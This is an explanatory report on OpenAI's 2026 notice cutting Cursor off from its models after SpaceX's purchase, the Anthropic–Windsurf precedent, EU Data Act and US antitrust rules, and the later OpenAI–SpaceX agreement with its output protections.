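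xAI is appealing a different case, in which it accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed that suit on 15 June, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI filed its notice of appeal in July.

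X and SpaceXAI are also suing OpenAI in Texas, accusing it of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September, and Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* describes an emergency motion by OpenAI to see the terms. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the remaining claims in March 2027. When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, companies belonging to Cursor's new owner were pursuing two separate cases against OpenAI.

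### Was it personal?

Altman and Brockman had reason to dislike Musk, who had tried to get a court to remove them from their jobs. The quarrel had flared up again in July, about seven weeks before the notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk joked on X about Altman's parole officer, while Altman accused Musk of selling stock market investors on data centres in space. It would be surprising if none of this had affected how OpenAI's leaders judged SpaceX.

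The notice's wording offers some support for the feud explanation. OpenAI named Musk three times in four paragraphs and did not mention Grok, although SpaceX's ownership of that competing model was a better reason for concern than the Twitter dispute. Still, OpenAI could hardly have explained its distrust of Musk's companies without naming him.

The lawsuits were also a practical reason for caution, and might have made even a company with no personal grudge hesitate. A supplier and a large customer regularly have to sort out problems together, such as an unexpected surge in requests or a suspicious account. That is harder when the customer's parent company is suing the supplier and the parent's controlling owner publicly insults the supplier's chief executive.

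Anthropic had similar commercial reasons to leave Cursor and similar grounds for distrust. It also sold a competing coding agent, and xAI had reportedly trained a coding model on Claude's outputs. Yet Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Unlike OpenAI, it was not in a long personal feud with Musk. But IDC pointed out that Anthropic was also renting computing power from SpaceX and had good reason to protect that arrangement. Either difference could explain why the two companies chose differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the feud mattered.

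The new agreement is stronger evidence that the feud was not decisive. On 26 November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) reported that OpenAI had chosen Gary Bornstein, a leading litigator at the law firm Cravath, to defend it at the Texas trial. Six days later OpenAI announced that its models would stay in Cursor. It may have had commercial reasons for changing its mind, but leaders who mainly wanted to hurt Musk would probably not have made a deal with his company while preparing to face it in court. They could, however, have wanted to hurt him at first and later decided that doing so would harm OpenAI too much.

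### Did OpenAI want to help Codex?

OpenAI had supplied Cursor with models for more than a year while selling Codex to the same developers. It was still supplying new models in July 2026, the month after SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor. If OpenAI had been determined to keep its models out of competing tools, it might have acted earlier.

This is weaker evidence against the competition explanation than it first appears. The supply contract may have required OpenAI to provide new models, and the change-of-control clause let it leave only after the sale closed. The timing fits all three explanations because the sale on 14 August gave Cursor an owner that OpenAI distrusted, gave it SpaceX's money and chips to compete harder with Codex, and put it under Musk's control.

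OpenAI's treatment of Copilot is more informative, because Copilot competes with Codex much as Cursor does, yet it got Astra a week after the notice. To make Codex the only major coding tool with Astra built in, OpenAI would have had to withhold the model from Copilot as well.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and sells OpenAI's models through Azure, so OpenAI may have had less freedom or desire to refuse Microsoft. A coding tool without such ties would be a better test, but Copilot at least shows that competition with Codex was not enough by itself to make OpenAI withhold a model.

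The decision would also have been expensive. By the spring OpenAI reportedly valued the partnership at more than $1 billion a year, about as much as Codex's entire annualised revenue in January. Suppose that 40% of that $1 billion had continued to reach OpenAI because developers used their own API keys or moved to Codex. OpenAI would then have lost $600 million a year in sales. If a typical new Codex customer paid $2,400 a year, it would have needed another 250,000 of them to make up the difference:

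$$\frac{\$600\text{ million}}{\$2{,}400} = 250{,}000$$

That is about a quarter of the million people who used Cursor every day in April, which seems far too many when OpenAI's models handled only around 5% of Cursor's traffic. The 40% and the $2,400 are assumptions, and OpenAI's lost profit would have been smaller than its lost sales, because it would have saved the cost of running the models and could perhaps have sold the freed capacity to someone else. Even so, OpenAI probably would not have recovered the money quickly through Codex.

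OpenAI might have accepted that loss for a longer-term advantage. Developers who got used to Codex might have stayed for years and brought their employers with them, and OpenAI would no longer have depended on a competitor to present its models well. IDC argued similarly that OpenAI placed strategic value on controlling how its strongest models reached developers. This is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to Copilot.

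OpenAI did not mention Codex in its notice, but it recommended Codex to Cursor's users on its help page. Neither fact is strong evidence of its motive. Codex was a sensible suggestion for people who might lose access to OpenAI's models in Cursor, and a company defending itself against a monopolisation claim has good reason not to announce that it is trying to weaken a competitor.

### How well does distrust fit?

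OpenAI kept supplying Cursor with its older models but withheld Astra, as one would expect if it feared copying, since SpaceX had more to gain from Astra's answers. Withholding Astra would also have helped OpenAI's own Codex compete with Cursor, but Copilot competes with Codex too, and OpenAI let it have Astra. That difference makes more sense if OpenAI was concerned about the company behind Cursor.

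The 76 days' notice does little to show whether OpenAI acted out of distrust, competition or hostility to Musk. SpaceX could have kept collecting answers from OpenAI's existing models during that time, so a supplier seriously worried about this would have wanted to leave sooner. An abrupt exit would also have hurt Musk more and might have sent more developers straight to Codex. OpenAI said it wanted to give developers as much time as it could, and it had reason to do so whatever its motive, since many of them were or could become its customers.

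OpenAI's decision to let developers keep using its models in Cursor with their own API keys doesn't settle which explanation is right. SpaceX could still have accessed the models' answers, developers would have kept using a competitor to Codex, and SpaceX would have kept their subscriptions. But the developers would have paid OpenAI directly, which made this a reasonable compromise under any of the three explanations.

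Distrust and competition are also hard to separate completely. If SpaceX had made only rockets and satellites, OpenAI would have had much less to fear from a breach of its terms, because SpaceX would have had no model to train on the answers from OpenAI's models. IDC described distillation as a "first-order competitive risk" and thought SpaceX's ownership of both Cursor and Grok gave OpenAI grounds for concern. In that sense, OpenAI was protecting its business even if its notice was entirely sincere.

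But it matters whether OpenAI was trying to stop its models from being used to improve Grok or to protect Codex from competition with Cursor. A stricter contract could limit what SpaceX did with the models' answers and give OpenAI some way to check, but it wouldn't make Cursor a weaker competitor to Codex. OpenAI's willingness to sign a new agreement is therefore easier to explain if it was mainly worried about what SpaceX would do with its models, particularly if the new terms gave it protection that the old contract lacked.

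## Have AI companies cut off rival-owned tools before, and does any rule prevent it?

In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude, with much less notice than OpenAI later gave Cursor. Eight weeks later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access. Probably no European or American rule would have stopped OpenAI from cutting off Cursor. The European Union's switching rules help customers who want to leave a supplier, and American antitrust law rarely requires a company to deal with a competitor.

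### Windsurf

Windsurf, formerly called Codeium, is an AI code editor like Cursor. In early May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. Windsurf recommended Claude to its users, so Anthropic might soon be supplying an OpenAI-owned competitor to Claude Code.

On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic was ending nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice (Blumberg, 2025, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models*). Anthropic had never supplied Windsurf directly with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough to meet demand. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that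 Windsurf therefore stopped offering the Claude 3 models to free users and people trying its Pro plan, unless they had their own API key. Windsurf also temporarily cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

Windsurf wrote in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* that it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity" for Claude, and that it feared Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry.

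Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, confirmed within days that the reported purchase was the main reason. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic wanted to focus on lasting partnerships. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which was probably real but doesn't explain why Windsurf lost its supply when other customers kept theirs. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might also have wanted to keep OpenAI from getting Claude's answers. OpenAI later had a similar fear about SpaceX.

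On 11 July Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf was off, partly because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google hired Mohan and several colleagues and licensed the technology for $2.4 billion. Three days later Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. There is no good evidence that Windsurf's loss of Claude caused OpenAI's deal to fail.

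Anthropic restored Windsurf's supply within about seven weeks, once OpenAI was no longer the buyer, which strongly supports Kaplan's account of the motive. Windsurf's new chief executive, Jeff Wang, said in the video announcing the sale that "we're friends with Anthropic again", according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) reported that by 23 July Windsurf was offering Claude Sonnet 4 directly to all its Pro and Teams customers.

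### OpenAI's own access to Claude

OpenAI was a customer of Anthropic. Its engineers had connected Claude to internal tools through the API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic was apparently already selling Claude to OpenAI when Kaplan said in June that doing so would be odd.

Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, and WIRED broke the story on 1 August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from reverse engineering its models or using them to develop competing products. Its spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code before GPT-5's launch and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports OpenAI's reply that it had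 used the access for benchmarking and safety improvements, which it called standard in the industry. Anthropic told WIRED that OpenAI could still have access for those two purposes. OpenAI released GPT-5 nine days after the cutoff.

Musk defended xAI in much the same way nine months later, but he had also admitted to some training on OpenAI's models, whereas OpenAI described only testing. Still, testing against a strong competitor can show engineers what to improve, so it may help build a competing product. OpenAI was entitled to object to what xAI did, but it was not in a good position to act as if only Musk's companies would breach such terms.

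### How the cases compare

| | Windsurf | OpenAI's access to Claude | Cursor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier and date | Anthropic, June 2025 | Anthropic, July 2025 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Customer's owner | Independent, but OpenAI was trying to buy it | None, as OpenAI was the customer | SpaceX |
| Reason given | Anthropic did not want to sell Claude to OpenAI, and was short of computing power | OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms | OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms |
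| Notice | Less than five days | None reported | 76 days |
| What remained available | Own API keys and limited capacity from other providers | Access for benchmarking and safety tests | Existing models until the shutoff, and own API keys afterwards |
| Outcome | The sale to OpenAI collapsed, and Anthropic restored direct access | OpenAI released GPT-5 as planned | The cutoff never took place, and OpenAI signed a new agreement |

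Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf is a much closer precedent than its cutoff of OpenAI, because Windsurf resold Claude to developers, while in OpenAI's case its own employees lost access.

Anthropic also moved earlier than OpenAI. It acted on reports of a purchase that never happened, while OpenAI waited until SpaceX owned Cursor. OpenAI may have waited because its change-of-control clause gave it no right to cancel before the sale closed. Anthropic's contract with Windsurf is not public, so it is unclear what allowed it to leave so quickly. Windsurf's users had a few days to find another model or set up a key, while Cursor's users could have spent weeks testing a replacement.

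*OpenAI Cut Off Cursor's Model Access* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Beam AI from soon after the notice, counted Cursor's cutoff as the third of its kind in fourteen months and said none of the three affected companies had caused its own. The count includes a cutoff that never took place. The second claim overlooks Anthropic's accusation against OpenAI, which concerned OpenAI's own staff.

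### Why did Anthropic keep supplying Cursor?

Anthropic promised Cursor more capacity in August 2026, even though Cursor was owned by the maker of Grok. The reasoning Kaplan gave in 2025 implied that Anthropic would be reluctant to sell Claude to such a company, and in January 2026 Anthropic had barred xAI's developers from using Claude.

IDC's explanation, that Anthropic wanted to protect its access to SpaceX's computing power, is conjecture. IDC inferred it from the contrast with Windsurf and cited no confirmation from anyone at either company. It also hedged in places, calling the explanation "plausible" and saying the arrangement "may" have outweighed concerns about competition.

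The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had been struggling with capacity for months and was renting a good part of SpaceX's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. In 2025, a chip shortage had been another reason to drop Windsurf, because its users' requests took up capacity that Anthropic could use elsewhere. In 2026, the shortage gave Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, Cursor's owner.

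Cursor was also a far more valuable customer than Windsurf. Windsurf had annualised sales of $82 million when Cognition bought it, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Cursor's were about $2.7 billion in the spring of 2026, roughly 33 times as much. Even if Windsurf had spent all of its sales revenue on Claude, Anthropic would have given up less than a tenth of the $1 billion a year that OpenAI reportedly earned from Cursor. Anthropic also stood to gain some of the Cursor business that OpenAI was about to give up. These commercial reasons might have been enough without the rented chips, but Anthropic has published nothing that shows how much weight it gave to each.

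### The European Union's switching rules

The European Union's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, is the closest European law on the subject. It has applied since 12 September 2025. Chapter VI, Articles 23 to 31, is meant to keep cloud customers from being locked into one provider. Article 23 requires providers to remove obstacles that keep a customer from ending a contract, signing with another provider or taking its data along.

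Article 25 sets the timetable for switching providers. The contract may require at most two months' notice, so if a customer in Munich gives notice on 1 March, the move begins by 1 May. The provider then normally has up to 30 days, until 31 May, to complete the move, and must help with the transfer and keep the service running in the meantime. After that, the customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. If completing the move in 30 days is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months, but it must justify the delay and keep the service running. From 12 January 2027, Article 29 also bans charges for switching.

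These duties begin only when the customer decides to switch. Article 2(34) defines switching as a customer changing from one service to another, and recital 85, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes it as "a customer-driven operation". If the provider in the example ends the contract on 1 March, Chapter VI sets no minimum notice period. The day after OpenAI's notice, The Next Web also wrote that the rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not customers whose provider cuts them off.

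A customer that received such a notice might try to gain time by announcing its own switch. The contract stays in force during the transfer, and Article 25(5) lets the customer extend that period once, for as long as it considers appropriate. This probably would not override a supplier's right to cancel. A recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman provides that existing rights to terminate contracts "should not be affected". But its examples are data protection and consumer laws, so it is not completely clear that it also protects a supplier's right under a change-of-control clause.

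Under Article 13, the Act's one rule on abrupt cancellation, courts must presume a contract term unfair if it lets the company that imposed it cancel at unreasonably short notice. They must consider how easily the other side could find a comparable service and how much money it would lose. The rule covers only terms about access to data and its use, and only if one company imposed them on another after refusing to negotiate. OpenAI's contract was for models, and OpenAI described it as custom, which suggests that the two sides negotiated it. Even if Article 13 applied, OpenAI's 76 days' notice would be much easier to defend than the five days Windsurf was given.

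### Is access to a model a covered service?

Chapter VI covers "data processing services". Article 2(8) defines these, in short, as digital services that give customers network access to a shared, adjustable pool of computing resources, quickly and with little help from the provider. Server rental clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether running a language model for customers does, because they are buying the model's output as well as computing resources.

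In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that an API sold to businesses and billed by the token is hard to exclude from the Act. Customers sign up without assistance and use as much or as little as they need, so in substance they are buying computing power. Gauci thinks the case is even stronger for models sold through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure, because the Act already covers the underlying cloud service.

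The opposing argument starts from music streaming, which the European Commission's guidance puts outside the definition because listeners pay for music and not for computing resources they can configure. *Data processing service*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, likewise excludes services where the customer uses only a function that data processing makes possible. Someone could argue that a developer who sends a question and gets code back is also using only such a function. Gauci accepts this argument for ordinary chatbots but not for a business API. *EU Data Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, treated AI services as an open question, and the courts have not settled it. Gauci's reading seems better for an API like OpenAI's, because Cursor used it as a component of its own product and bought as much capacity as its users required.

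The switching rules probably did not cover OpenAI's supply to Cursor, because Article 1(3) limits them to services for customers in the EU and OpenAI's customer was a company in San Francisco. Cursor's European users might have had rights against Cursor, if its own service falls under the Act. They could have used those rights to move their data to another tool, but not to make OpenAI keep supplying Cursor.

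### When American law requires a company to supply a competitor

In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the US Supreme Court recognised a private company's right to choose whom it deals with, as long as it does not aim to create or maintain a monopoly. Companies that agree to boycott someone face stricter rules, but nothing suggests that OpenAI acted with anyone else. OpenAI would therefore have faced little antitrust risk unless it had monopoly power in some market or was dangerously close to gaining it.

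Even a monopolist rarely has to help a rival. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of the four ski mountains in Aspen had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then ended it and refused to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales to hurt a smaller competitor, without a good business reason. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described that decision as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

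Like the ski company, OpenAI would have given up a great deal of revenue by ending a voluntary arrangement with a competitor, one that had lasted nearly four years. But a lawsuit by Cursor would probably have failed. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI all sold strong coding models, so OpenAI would have been hard to portray as a monopolist, especially after Truell had put its share of Cursor's traffic at 5%. OpenAI could also have cited Musk's testimony about xAI as a business reason for its distrust, and developers could still have used its models in Cursor with their own keys.

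No regulator or antitrust lawyer appears to have commented publicly on whether OpenAI's notice was lawful. X and SpaceXAI already had a case in Texas accusing OpenAI of monopolisation, but it concerns chatbots, and there is no report that they tried to add Cursor to it.

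## Why did the cutoff not happen?

OpenAI kept supplying Cursor, though no law obliged it to. It first extended the November deadline and then signed a new agreement with SpaceX. OpenAI said that the agreement adds stronger protections for its models and that the two companies had made technical progress together. The protections are probably a large part of the reason, because they cover the outputs that SpaceX could have used to train Grok. Commercial interests probably helped too, but journalists' explanations of how are conjecture.

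### From the extension to the agreement

On 12 November, the proposed shutoff date, OpenAI extended Cursor's access to the models it already offered and promised further updates. Reuters called the extension temporary. It lasted until the two companies announced their agreement on 2 December.

The extension suggests that the talks Truell had mentioned in August were still going on and that OpenAI thought they might succeed. If OpenAI had stopped supplying Cursor on 12 November, many developers would have moved their work to other models and perhaps back again three weeks later.

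It also suggests that OpenAI didn't consider a few more weeks of supply very dangerous. If Cursor received 500,000 OpenAI answers a day, the rate assumed earlier for illustration, SpaceX could have collected another 10 million during the extension. But those answers would have come from GPT-5.6 and older models, which Grok already roughly matched at coding, and OpenAI was still withholding Astra.

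When SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build on 30 November, it said that other companies' models would stay in the product. The agreement came two days later, so SpaceX probably already expected OpenAI's models to be among them.

On 2 December, Grok Build announced on X that it had the GPT-6 models, and OpenAI posted its own announcement minutes later, Constantin reported. OpenAI called it "good news for builders" and credited the teams at both companies. The tone was much friendlier than in August.

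### What the agreement contains

Grok Build will keep the OpenAI models that Cursor already had and add the GPT-6 family. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与SpaceX达成新协议，GPT-6.2将接入Grok Build* (2026) and Reuters both name version 6.2 of Astra and the cheaper Sol. OpenAI said the agreement would bring Astra to more developers and businesses. Reuters wrote that the models "will be available", while Constantin wrote that Grok Build already had them. Both could be right if SpaceX was adding them over a few days.

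OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so Grok Build got the current version. Some reports of the agreement wrongly described Astra as unreleased, probably because OpenAI had called it an upcoming model in August. 李 wrongly dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to 30 November.

OpenAI also said that the agreement includes stronger protections on how its models and their outputs can be used, and that it had improved its own safeguards. The mention of outputs is the best clue to what the companies negotiated. A supplier worried only about hackers would mainly want to control who uses the model and for what. Rules about outputs also cover what happens to an answer after the model writes it, including whether SpaceX may train Grok on it.

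Grok Build confirmed the deal and said it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models". This policy statement doesn't show how long SpaceX has promised to offer OpenAI's models or how long OpenAI has promised to supply them.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company disclosed the price. If SpaceX agreed to pay more than Cursor had paid, money may have been a major reason OpenAI changed its mind. If the price stayed the same or fell, the protections were probably more important. The companies have also not published the protections, explained how OpenAI will check that SpaceX follows them, or described the "important technical progress" that OpenAI said made the arrangement possible.

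The phrase suggests that engineers built something, since lawyers could have added a ban on training without their help. They may have built a system that labels every answer with the model that wrote it and keeps OpenAI's answers out of SpaceXAI's training data. Labelling each answer as it arrives is much easier than sorting Cursor's data by origin afterwards.

Grok Build could also delete OpenAI's answers from its servers once the developer receives them. That would give SpaceX less to misuse, but it would be awkward for cloud agents, which need to keep their work for hours while the developer's computer is off. SpaceX would still control the servers and the software on them, so OpenAI would need a way to confirm the deletion.

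The progress may instead have concerned Astra's safeguards. Engineers at the two companies might have let Grok Build ask the user to review a flagged action, as ChatGPT and Codex can, instead of stopping the task. They might also have had it send OpenAI a code for each user, so that OpenAI could block one suspicious person without interrupting everyone else. Both are guesses about what the companies built.

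### Could OpenAI detect cheating?

The most direct method is an audit, in which OpenAI or an outside firm that both companies accept could inspect SpaceXAI's training data and the programs that select it. SpaceXAI would have good reason to resist, because its training data is among its most valuable secrets and OpenAI is a competitor. An outside auditor would reduce that problem but could inspect only the data that SpaceXAI made available.

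OpenAI could also test Grok from outside. It could open ordinary Grok Build accounts, have Astra solve invented problems in distinctive ways, and later check whether a new version of Grok knew those solutions. Suppose SpaceXAI secretly trained on a random 1% of Astra's answers and OpenAI had planted 500 of them. The probability that none of the planted answers got into the training data would be

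$$(1 - 0.01)^{500} \approx 0.007$$

or less than 1%. But language models often don't memorise something they have seen only once, so Grok might fail to reproduce the solutions even if SpaceXAI had trained on them. The test would be more likely to expose large-scale copying than an occasional lapse. There is no evidence that OpenAI uses it with SpaceX.

### OpenAI's need for revenue

TechCrunch, a technology news site, suggested on 2 December that OpenAI wanted Cursor's revenue before listing its shares on the stock market. That is plausible. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of his newsletter, recalls rumours in June that OpenAI had filed for a listing or was about to. In a listing, OpenAI's leaders would have had to explain to investors why they were giving up a customer reportedly worth more than $1 billion a year.

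Revenue can explain why OpenAI was willing to talk, but it explains the reversal only if OpenAI's need for money grew during the autumn or it had underestimated how much revenue it would lose. When OpenAI gave notice in August, it already knew what Cursor was worth, and the rumours of a listing were two months old.

Continuing to supply Cursor also means giving up the advantage that IDC had expected Codex to gain from the cutoff. But IDC also thought the cutoff would give SpaceX more reason to combine Cursor's software with Grok and make Grok a direct competitor to the leading coding models. If OpenAI's leaders came to share that view, they might have decided that cutting off Cursor would help the competitor they were worried about.

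### SpaceX's interest in its purchase

TechCrunch also suggested that SpaceX wanted to protect its purchase. SpaceX had issued $60 billion of its own shares to buy Cursor, which sells customers a choice of models, and OpenAI's newest models had apparently been missing from it for three months. Musk had written in August that he couldn't care less, but SpaceX still negotiated and signed an agreement.

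SpaceX could also offer OpenAI protections without giving up much. If OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic, SpaceX could promise not to train on their answers and still use the rest of the data, subject to its customers' privacy settings and other suppliers' terms. SpaceX would give up more under that promise once Astra arrived, but without an agreement it would have received very few of Astra's answers anyway.

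This seems the most convincing of the commercial explanations. Each company could offer the other something valuable while giving up fairly little, provided OpenAI could trust or check SpaceX's promise. The explanation also works even if neither company had become friendlier towards the other.

### A computing deal?

The third suggestion was that OpenAI might rent computing power from SpaceX, as Anthropic does. Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would pay $1.25 billion a month for most of the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX has since signed similar contracts with other AI companies.

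| Customer | Payment per month | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | From May 2026, with an initial commitment of six months |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029, with lower payments before October |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | July 2026 to May 2029 |

Anthropic, Google and Reflection, a startup founded by two former DeepMind researchers, together pay SpaceX about $2.3 billion a month for computing power, or almost $28 billion a year. The figures for Anthropic and Google come from *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (虎嗅网, 2026), and those for Reflection come from *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* (Curry, 2026).

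SpaceX had spare computing capacity to rent out because of a planning mistake at Colossus 1. xAI had installed several types of GPU there, which made it difficult to train Grok. When thousands of chips train one model, they have to exchange results constantly, so the faster ones wait for the slower ones. xAI moved the training to Colossus 2 and left much of the older site idle. A mixture of chips matters less to a company that wants to run finished models, because each group of chips can answer separate requests.

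*Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had been tightening its customers' usage limits as demand for Claude Code grew, and that it loosened them as soon as it announced the deal. The article also reports that Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months earlier. Musk will do business with a competitor he has publicly insulted, so his quarrel with OpenAI did not necessarily rule out a similar deal.

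Anthropic also made its deal while it had reason to distrust SpaceX. 虎嗅网 reports that xAI's engineers were still using Claude in mid-May, after Anthropic had cut them off in January. Anthropic may not have known this when it signed, but if it did, it decided the computing power was worth the risk.

Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported in late November that renting out computing brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk had warned it might be more profitable than developing new AI. Parekh credits the AI business with SpaceX's first profit as a public company, which it reported in October. Because SpaceX earns so much from its competitors, it has more to lose from a reputation for breaking contracts with them. This may have made OpenAI slightly less worried about SpaceX, even though OpenAI had no computing deal with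 it.

There is no direct evidence of such a deal. OpenAI and SpaceX mentioned only models, protections and technical progress. A contract the size of Anthropic's would have been far larger than the agreement about Cursor, since Anthropic pays SpaceX more in a month than Cursor would have paid OpenAI in a year at its reported spring rate. The companies would have had little reason to announce the smaller deal and hide the larger one, which SpaceX's investors would have welcomed.

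SpaceX disclosed its contract with Google in a regulatory filing, and it might do the same for one with OpenAI. American companies generally have four business days to report a major agreement outside their ordinary business, so the deadline here would be 8 December. SpaceX might argue that renting out computing is now part of its ordinary business, so the lack of a filing by then would not completely rule out a deal.

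### Does the agreement meet OpenAI's August objections?

OpenAI had objected that it could not trust Musk's companies and that it was more accountable for how people used Astra. The new agreement probably deals with the second concern better than the first. By December, OpenAI had been supplying Astra through Copilot, Azure and Amazon Bedrock for about three months, so it had some experience of how its safeguards worked in other companies' products. It could improve those safeguards on its own computers without relying on SpaceX's good faith. Any technical work on Grok Build could have dealt with weaknesses specific to that product.

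Distrust is hard to overcome with another contract, because if OpenAI was right that SpaceX might ignore its terms, SpaceX could ignore stricter terms too. Stronger protections help only if they make misuse technically difficult, let OpenAI discover it, or attach a penalty large enough to matter to a company valued at around $2 trillion. The agreement may do all of this, but nobody outside the two companies can tell.

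It is also unclear how the protections apply to older data. SpaceX may still have OpenAI answers that Cursor stored before December, and may already have used some of them to train Grok. OpenAI could have asked SpaceX to delete the stored answers, but deleting them would not remove their influence from a model already trained on them. It is similarly unclear whether the protections cover answers that developers get with their own API keys, because those developers have separate agreements with OpenAI.

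Much depends on how easily OpenAI can end the new agreement. Its old right to cancel because of the sale has probably expired. If the new agreement lets OpenAI suspend the supply on reasonable suspicion, it is in a stronger position than if it had let the old contract continue. If it has to prove a breach first, it has accepted much of the risk it tried to avoid in August, and SpaceX now has access to Astra.
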